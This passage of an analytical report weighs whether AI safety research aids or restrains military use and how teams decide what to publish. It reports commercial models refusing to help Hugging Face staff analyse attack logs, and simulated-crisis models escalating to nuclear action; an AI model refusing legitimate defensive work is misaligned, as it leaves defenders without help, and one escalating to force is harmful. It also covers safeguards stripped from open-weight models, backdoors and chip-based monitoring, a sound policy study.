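People who favour military alignment research reply that unreliable systems kill people nobody meant to kill. According to the Brennan Center, inaccurate AI-generated intelligence on militants' identities and locations contributed to Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. Better systems would probably have prevented some of those deaths. Trump also claims in his order that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

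The number of mistaken strikes depends on both how many targets an army hits and how often it misidentifies them. Suppose an army hits 1,000 targets and misidentifies 10% of them, making 100 mistaken strikes. If a better system halves the error rate, the army makes 50 mistaken strikes if it still hits 1,000 targets, but 150 if the system lets it find and hit 3,000. Halving the error rate reduces mistaken strikes only if the army hits fewer than twice as many targets as before.

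There is some reason to expect more strikes. A source in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) says that about two weeks into a war, a force has worked through its prepared list and commanders begin "demanding targets". People may also check a system less carefully once it has been right many times in a row. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects users' judgement.

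Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question: the numbers of strikes and mistaken deaths with and without a more reliable system. Existing rules don't make up for the missing figures. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous testing before deployment. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't cover decision support systems, which analyse intelligence or recommend targets for a person to approve. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* adds that these systems are already used in war, and that neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm they may do to civilians. Trump told the Pentagon in June to update the directive, but his order doesn't mention decision support.

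The reply is therefore strongest where reliability is unlikely to lead to more attacks, such as in teaching an air-defence system to recognise friendly aircraft. It is weaker for software designed to produce targets faster.

### Robustness, interpretability and testing

Robust refusals make it harder for foreign soldiers to trick a model on a public service into helping them. But many of the same techniques protect military systems from attack. DARPA wants models that still work after an adversary has slipped a few malicious files into their training data, and groups of agents that can finish a mission when some of them have been compromised. It also wants systems that keep learning during operations, having decided that the benefits "outweigh the risks" of an enemy corrupting what they learn. So far, the evidence suggests that this research does more to help military use than to restrain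 it. DARPA is recruiting researchers to make military systems more robust, while the safeguards that developers build into open-weight models still fail when users retrain them.

Research on attacks can instead discourage military use. When researchers show how to extract a model's training data or plant a hidden flaw in it, they give a cautious army a reason to keep the model out of its weapons. That may delay adoption until someone repairs the weakness, and the published attack will usually help with the repair.

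Interpretability could help outsiders hold armed forces to account. After the strike on the school in Minab, nobody outside the military could establish what part Claude had played. DARPA wants tools that trace a failure back through a long series of steps and keep verifiable records of what a system did. An inspector general could use those tools to investigate a strike, but an officer could also use them to get a system approved. DARPA also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but false and lead people to trust a system too much. Neither the benefit nor the harm can be large yet. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not mature enough to give evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

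Testing for dangerous capabilities can lead to restrictions on a model, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. But a test that identifies a dangerous model also shows a military what it could gain from using that model, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos.

Researchers also test for weaknesses that should make an army hesitate to use a model. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Later work found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not eliminate it. These were simulations, and the models had no information about real command procedures, but the results are a good argument against letting such models decide on the use of force.

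Whether a bad evaluation result stops a deployment depends on who receives it. DARPA wants evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in the field, so that officials can use them as evidence when they approve a system. The same evidence could persuade them to reject it. But if the Pentagon treats testing as an obstacle, a good result may speed up deployment while a bad one does little to delay it.

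### What the safety frameworks leave out

Leading developers use documents called frontier safety frameworks to set out which dangers they test for and which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's list was similar but added nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. Anthropic set thresholds for AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of its weapons thresholds referred explicitly to helping state programmes.

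None of the three frameworks included conventional targeting, military intelligence or mass surveillance among its main risk categories. They would cover a state seeking help with a biological weapon, but not a military team selecting targets. Developers address those three uses in their usage policies, which they can change for a particular customer. They also revise the frameworks often, so an assessor should check the current text.

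*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) was an early criticism of this focus. It argued that the attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was hiding the use of AI to find, watch and choose targets, which already threatened civilians. Its main examples were Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza. These were not general-purpose models, but Khlaaf and her co-authors thought they set a precedent for general-purpose models. Rules based on how much computing power a developer uses, or on whether it publishes the weights, would not prevent such uses.

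Khlaaf and colleagues proposed removing personal data from the training of commercial models and separating military AI from those models. Since then, general-purpose models have come into use in targeting, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has drawn public attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump has revoked the order whose computing thresholds Khlaaf and colleagues had criticised. In June he also rejected separation by ordering agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and to build their own where those are unsuitable.

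Events have largely confirmed the warning. But removing personal data has the same weakness as other data filters, because an analyst can give the model an army's own intercepts and phone records. It might still help people whose names and addresses a model would otherwise reveal to anyone who asked. Separating military models from commercial ones would do more, because an army with its own model would no longer benefit from every improvement to the commercial ones. It would also cost the army much more, which helps explain why the White House prefers commercial technology.

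A later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), warns that governments and companies are using the language of safety while accepting lower standards for military AI than for other safety-critical systems. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* criticizes discussions of AI safety for ignoring military systems altogether. That has been less true since DARPA and CNAS began addressing the subject in 2026, though both want safer military AI so that the armed forces can use more of it.

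### Research meant to restrain armies

A smaller body of research aims to limit what armed forces do with AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, urge AI researchers to help develop arms control. They explain why compliance would be hard to check by comparing AI with Soviet missiles. A 1987 treaty banned one missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable way to determine from outside whether an AI model would escalate a crisis.

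Their paper only proposes research. One idea is to limit the computing power that armed forces use for AI. This would work only if more computing power made military systems more dangerous, which Fujimoto and Benz call a hypothesis and want others to test. Small, specialised models already pick out ships or vehicles, which is a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

Fujimoto and Benz also give the arguments against their position. Inspections may reveal weaknesses an enemy can exploit. The treaty against biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, partly because civilian laboratories use the same methods as weapons programs, and AI would probably be harder to inspect. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, so this is a bad time to ask the major powers for a new kind of agreement.

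Hardware could provide some of the missing evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each carry a second, tamper-resistant processor. This processor could record how the chip is used, or block uses that break an agreed rule. A military data centre could stay disconnected from the internet and release only a short, verifiable statement that it had complied.

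Rivals would have to trust the chips. Among other checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of one chip in a thousand. The chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised chips is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 chips but less than 10% for 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, so the check is useful against this. But Aarne and Petrie note that smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised chip.

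Some components exist, including security processors and open-source designs for them, but nobody has built the complete system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate that the technology may need several more years. Aarne and Petrie call using it to enforce rules inside weapons "quite speculative". A chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. An army might also replace the restricted chips as soon as a war began.

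Patell and Guest have the narrower aim of preventing a rival from attacking the United States out of fear that it was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. The United States could do this by making it more believable that it would not use such power to threaten another country's survival. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. Congress could also get more say over a first strike and see more of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes.

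A promise made now is hard to believe because it would have to hold after the United States had become far stronger, and perhaps under different leaders. A technical guarantee would be more convincing, but trained refusals are too unreliable and too easy to remove to provide one. A rival would also need to know that there were no secret models. Patell and Guest offer these measures as options to consider and have tested none of them. Even if all of them worked, the Pentagon could keep using Maven and GenAI.mil as it does now, because neither threatens a country's survival.

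Verification could make some military uses more acceptable. If a state could prove that a person approves every strike, its critics would have less reason to object to AI that proposes the targets. People who oppose only fully autonomous weapons would welcome that result, but people who oppose all military use of AI would not.

### Questions for a proposed project

*Safety isn’t safety without a social model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the effect of a technical idea depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A funder or laboratory can apply this to a particular project by asking:

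1. Which military use should decline, and whose? A project with no answer may still be worth funding, but not as a way to reduce military use.
2. Who could use the result first? A better way to detect false accounts mainly helps the developer of a public service, while a better way to certify autonomous agents also helps a weapons programme. The answer may depend on whether the researchers publish, which is a separate decision.
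3. Would armed forces get the same result without this project? If DARPA already pays several teams to do the work, one more will make little difference. If DARPA calls the problem neglected, a solution could matter a lot.
4. Would success lead an army to let a model make decisions that people make now? This is the most likely way for alignment research to change military practice.
5. Whose instructions will the improved model follow, and can a military customer replace them with its own?
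6. If the project is a test, who will see a bad result, and can they stop the deployment?
7. What will exist when the money runs out: a working tool, a prototype or a proposal? Most research on restraint is still at the proposal stage, so a modest prototype could add more than another list of options.
8. What would show that the project had backfired? One sign would be a military contract that requires the project's method as a condition of approval. The funder should decide before the work starts what it would do then.

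## Deciding what to publish and release: openness against control

A developer can close an account on a hosted model or change what the model refuses to do, but it cannot take back a published method. A research team whose work could help armed forces therefore needs to know, before it publishes, what it would release, who would gain from it, which of them could get the same thing anyway, and what would be lost by keeping it secret.

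### Ideas, papers, code, data and weights

One project can produce an idea, a paper explaining it, working code, training data and model weights, and the team can release each separately. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that these outputs help different people. A new insight is most useful to skilled groups that had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled users more, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train the model.

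Shevlane and Dafoe say that the users who gain most from published research are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it alone. For a modest improvement in computer vision, a leading military laboratory may be above this zone, and an armed group with no programmers may be below it.

The form of a release can affect how many people are able to misuse it. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, note that a theoretical paper takes more work to misuse than a mature software package. Even skilled engineers may struggle with code that lacks documentation or tests. Adding a tutorial and an installer is therefore a second decision about release, though few teams would think of it that way.

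### When publishing helps the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. Defenders gain if the publication reveals a problem they didn't know about, a good solution exists, and people can adopt it easily.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, provided the company has time to fix it first. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, so researchers commonly warn the company first and publish later. Weaknesses in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses have no vaccine, so instructions for making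 such a virus would help an attacker far more than a doctor.

Like flaws in physical locks, the weaknesses that AI can exploit are often harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

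The framework only partly fits military use. It can treat states as attackers, since one of its examples is nuclear research in the 1960s. Publishing methods of enriching uranium would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping anyone defend against a nuclear attack. Most military AI is different, because an army that uses a published method may be defending its country lawfully, and the same army can be attacker and defender in one week. The framework provides no way to decide whose gain counts as a harm, so an assessor has to decide that before using it.

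Defenders may also have nothing to patch, because a method that helps a drone recognise the ground does not exploit a flaw in anybody's system. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a drone can approach a large site from many directions, and in 2020 they knew of no cheap and effective defence. Publication could still help defenders a little if the paper reports when the method fails. For example, an army that learns that repeated patterns confuse the drone could paint them on a runway.

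Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result, so their own choice makes no difference. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with subtracting displacement, which counts every substitute a blocked user can find. Counting substitutes predicts what one team will achieve by withholding a result, while the rule for the whole field helps a conference or funder choose a policy. If some laboratories will publish regardless, a team that follows the rule on its own may give up the benefits of publishing and prevent very little.

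### Who could have had it anyway

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. In it, each group eventually gets a substitute for a withheld AI model through theft, distillation, its own research or a competitor's release. If a group gets substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λt). An immediate release would raise its chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount.

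In Commey's starting case, well-resourced adversaries take an average of about 1.05 years to get a substitute for what was withheld, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year without a release, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing at the start would have raised the share with access by 39 percentage points among the adversaries and 50 among the defenders, so secrecy holds back the defenders more.

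This doesn't mean the developer should publish, because a third group, opportunists with few other ways to get the capability, would gain almost the full 100 points. Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the model, a substitute is either adequate or useless, but an army can often start with a poor one.

### Releasing in stages, or without handing over the model

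Staged release limits the damage from a mistake by spreading publication over time. OpenAI introduced it for language models with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest 264 days later. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said the gaps would "allow time for risk analyses", and that findings from the smaller versions would guide decisions about the larger ones. Between releases, it worked with outside partners, observed how people used GPT-2 and studied how to detect text the model had generated.

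A staged release can hold back a model only until someone leaks or copies it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easy it was. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

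Some developers now leave little or no time between offering hosted access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss had no gap. A developer may find an embarrassing fault in eleven days, but could hardly learn whether an army is building something with the model.

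Delaying public release can also give chosen defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. In Commey's model, this works only if the defenders put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and adversaries need 1.05 years, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time, and a one-year head start only 64%. Reducing the time defenders need would help more than delaying the release further.

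Structured access lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes it as offering "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system. The developer limits who may use the system and for what, and stops users from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users access over a network. Anthropic's tiers of vetted access to its cyber models follow the same principle.

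Shevlane mainly argues that withholding selected information works badly for practical knowledge, because users either know too little to use a technology or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that a chatbot would give offensive answers, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a replacement for that code online had a working chatbot. A developer that offers the technology as a hosted service can instead allow some uses and refuse others.

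Shevlane acknowledges that this works much less well for software that runs on the user's own machine. Many military systems need such software because a drone or a ship may lose its connection. An army that can't depend on a hosted model has a strong reason to look for one it can copy.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Because researchers could download and attack supposedly tamper-resistant models, they could show that the models lose their safeguards. If the developers had described their results without releasing the models, the field might still believe the early claims.

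Withholding code or prompts is not a reliable sign of care. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of the 27 that released their code or prompts, 70% acknowledged that the work could be misused and 41% offered defensive advice or other countermeasures. Of the 27 that released neither, the figures were 44% and 26%. Some teams may have withheld their code for commercial reasons or because it was untidy. With groups this small, the gap in countermeasures could be due to chance.

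Control also leaves users dependent on a few companies. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's staff tried to use commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, so the sensitive records also stayed inside the company. Commey, who recounts the case, warns that a single incident cannot show how often refusals obstruct defenders. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open-weight model ready as a fallback.

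Rules about who may take part can exclude far more people than intended. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, adopted a policy that effectively barred papers from organisations under US sanctions, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. NeurIPS (2026) then apologised and corrected the policy, explaining that it had linked to a US government tool covering many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The policy excluded people by employer, while the US order on Claude Fable 5 in June excluded them by nationality.

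Shutting researchers out can also hide military work. Reporters learned of the PLA-linked tool ChatBIT from a paper its developers published. If Chinese laboratories stop presenting their work abroad, foreign analysts will have less evidence of what the PLA is doing.

Finally, secrecy favours states that already have access. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations, though Anthropic kept the model from the public. This is an advantage of control for someone who wants to supply only the American side, but a disadvantage for a small country that has to defend its networks without Mythos.

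### What openness costs

Open release has drawbacks on each of the same points. Enemies can study published code as closely as friendly researchers do, and sometimes they can alter it. Righetti and Boulanin cite an attempt to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program distributed with the Linux operating system. Most users of ROS, a popular open toolkit for robots, admit that they invest too little in security.

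Anyone can use what is openly released, including armed groups. For almost a decade, Islamic State and similar groups have adapted commercial drones and open-source control software for attacks. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in drones that destroy themselves on impact. The Robot Operating System (ROS) now has a military branch called ROS-M. Righetti and Boulanin stress that military use isn't necessarily misuse, and many people would count Ukraine's use of Betaflight as a benefit of openness. But Betaflight's developers had no way to let Ukraine use the program while denying it to Islamic State.

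Openness doesn't end dependence or equalise power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips) to run Kimi K3. A national laboratory may have that many but a small hospital does not, so a release that is nominally for everyone can still benefit a large army. Publication is also permanent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems able to produce new knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible, so it recommends several levels of structured access.

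Neither openness nor control is always better. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range and 32.3% with a wider one. The model is useful for showing a team which facts its choice depends on, but not for making the choice.

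### How export law treats published work

Export law often treats full publication more leniently than limited release. Under the US Commerce Department's rules, unclassified technology and software count as "published" once anyone can get them and pass them on freely, and most published material then falls outside the rules. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting something on a public website is enough. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, also counts, provided the sender intends to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it.

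A team that posts its code publicly may need no licence, but sending the same code privately to one trusted foreign company might require one, depending on the technology and the destination. Structured access can therefore be legally harder than open release, even though it gives the team more control.

The exemption does not cover classified work. Files that a machine can use directly to produce certain guns remain controlled even when they are online, and published encryption software must meet extra conditions to qualify. The State Department has separate rules for arms, and BIS regulations don't cover items that only the State Department controls. A team that writes missile guidance software therefore can't assume that posting it online makes it legal to export.

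The short-lived US control on model weights also exempted published work. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but not to open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing the model's weights.

China proposed similar exemptions on 16 October 2026, in a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export controls. The controls would not cover technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, or access to hosted models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that the first release of a restricted technology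 might still need a licence. In the United States, by contrast, posting a technology publicly is generally enough to exempt it.

The draft is stricter about technology closely tied to the state. It would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public consultation on the draft was due to close on 15 November, with final rules to follow. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China did so, users elsewhere would have fewer substitutes for restricted American models, so withholding an American model would delay them longer.

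### What happened with encryption

US law treats encryption specially because of an earlier attempt to control published code. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In 1991 PGP, a free encryption program by the American engineer Phil Zimmermann, spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years but brought no charges. The rules restricted software on a disk but not the same code in a printed book, so supporters exported a later version on paper and scanned it into computers in Europe.

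American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad while foreign competitors offered strong products. The government gave up most of the export controls in January 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weakened encryption.

The controls probably gave the intelligence agencies some benefit by slowing the arrival of strong encryption in ordinary foreign products. But they did little against a determined user who could download PGP, and they left civilians less secure. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added controls on intrusion software, which critics have also faulted. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that these controls hinder researchers who share software flaws across borders.

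Encryption is a poor guide to controlling the largest AI models. PGP was a small program that ran on a home computer, and mathematicians in many countries could write something similar. Few organisations can train a leading AI model, and its developer can sell access without releasing it. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a targeting system helps its users find people to attack. Encryption is a better guide to controlling a compact method that a competent engineer can rebuild from a paper.

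### A worked example: better vision for small drones

Suppose a university team finds a training method that makes small vision models more reliable on drones. The models recognise landmarks and obstacles through dust, glare and motion blur, and run on a cheap chip without a network connection. Farmers could use the drones to inspect crops, and rescuers could use them to search a collapsed building. An army could use the same models to navigate drones when an enemy jams satellite signals, or to follow a vehicle. The military use is easy to predict. Righetti and Boulanin name vision-based navigation software as an obvious aid to drone surveillance and strikes.

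The team has a paper, code, 40,000 labelled images and trained weights. The models are small enough to train cheaply, so withholding only the weights would hardly delay anyone. The code would save a group with weak engineering skills months of work. The images could matter too if they show something hard to photograph.

Next the team estimates who could manage without it. These numbers are invented, and the percentages come from Commey's formula.

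| User | Average time to match the method alone | Has it after two years if the team publishes nothing | Added by immediate full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large army | 1 year | 86% | 14 points |
| Small civilian drone firm | 3 years | 49% | 51 points |
| Armed group | 5 years | 33% | 67 points |

On these assumptions, full publication helps the large army least, the civilian firm more, and the armed group most.

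| Option | Likely military gain | Civilian loss | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Highest, especially for small forces | None | None |
| Publish the paper now and the code, images and weights after a year | Nearly as high for large armies; small forces mostly wait | Small firms mostly wait too | The team can cancel the later release but not recall the paper |
| Structured access to the code, with no detailed paper | Low if vetting works; higher if a user leaks the code | Moderate, as some honest users fail the checks or never apply | The team can stop admitting users but can't recall their copies |
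| Release nothing | Limited to what armies discover or the university supplies | Highest, and no outsider can check the results | The team can publish later |

A year's delay in releasing the code would barely affect the large army, whose engineers could rebuild it from the paper. If the paper alone doesn't help weaker groups, about 82% of armed groups and 72% of small civilian firms would still lack the method at the end of that year, so delay alone can't hold back the armed groups without also holding back the firms.

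Structured access could work if the team gives the code to known farming, rescue and inspection firms during the year. A drone without a connection couldn't use a model that runs remotely, so each firm would need its own copy. The team could supply a locked version that recognises crops or power lines but not vehicles. However, a skilled user might unlock it, and a front company might pass the team's checks. The team should also ask the university's lawyers whether sharing the code privately with foreign firms needs an export licence.

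Armed forces may get the method even if the university doesn't release it publicly. If the university licenses it to a company that supplies the national army, that army gets it and rivals do not. Someone worried about adversaries might welcome this result, but an opponent of all military use would find that withholding the method prevents less than it seems to.

Righetti and Boulanin suggest scoring a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each rated from one to three. The team might rate misuse of the full package as highly likely (3) and moderately severe (2). The resulting score of 6 is high in their grid and warrants strong measures. The paper alone might score 4 (2 × 2), which is medium. But these scores don't account for what users could get elsewhere, so they overstate how much the team can prevent a large army from doing. Righetti and Boulanin also recommend consulting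 people with different interests. In this case, they should include someone who might use the method in a rescue and someone who has lived under drone attack.

If the team's main worry is armed groups, its best choice is probably to publish the paper, share the code with vetted civilian firms, and wait a year before releasing the code publicly. If its main worry is a large army, holding back the code would achieve almost nothing. Withholding the paper as well would achieve only a little more, since the army would probably find the method anyway. It would also hurt civilian users far more than the army. A team that considers military use acceptable has little reason to delay.

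If the method works only because of the 40,000 images, and nobody else can collect similar ones, the team could instead publish the paper and code and restrict the images. If the improvement prevents drones from falling on people, the case for releasing the code early is much stronger, because each month of delay means more injuries. The team should also check every few months whether anyone else has published something equivalent, and release the code once somebody has, because holding it back would no longer delay anyone for long.
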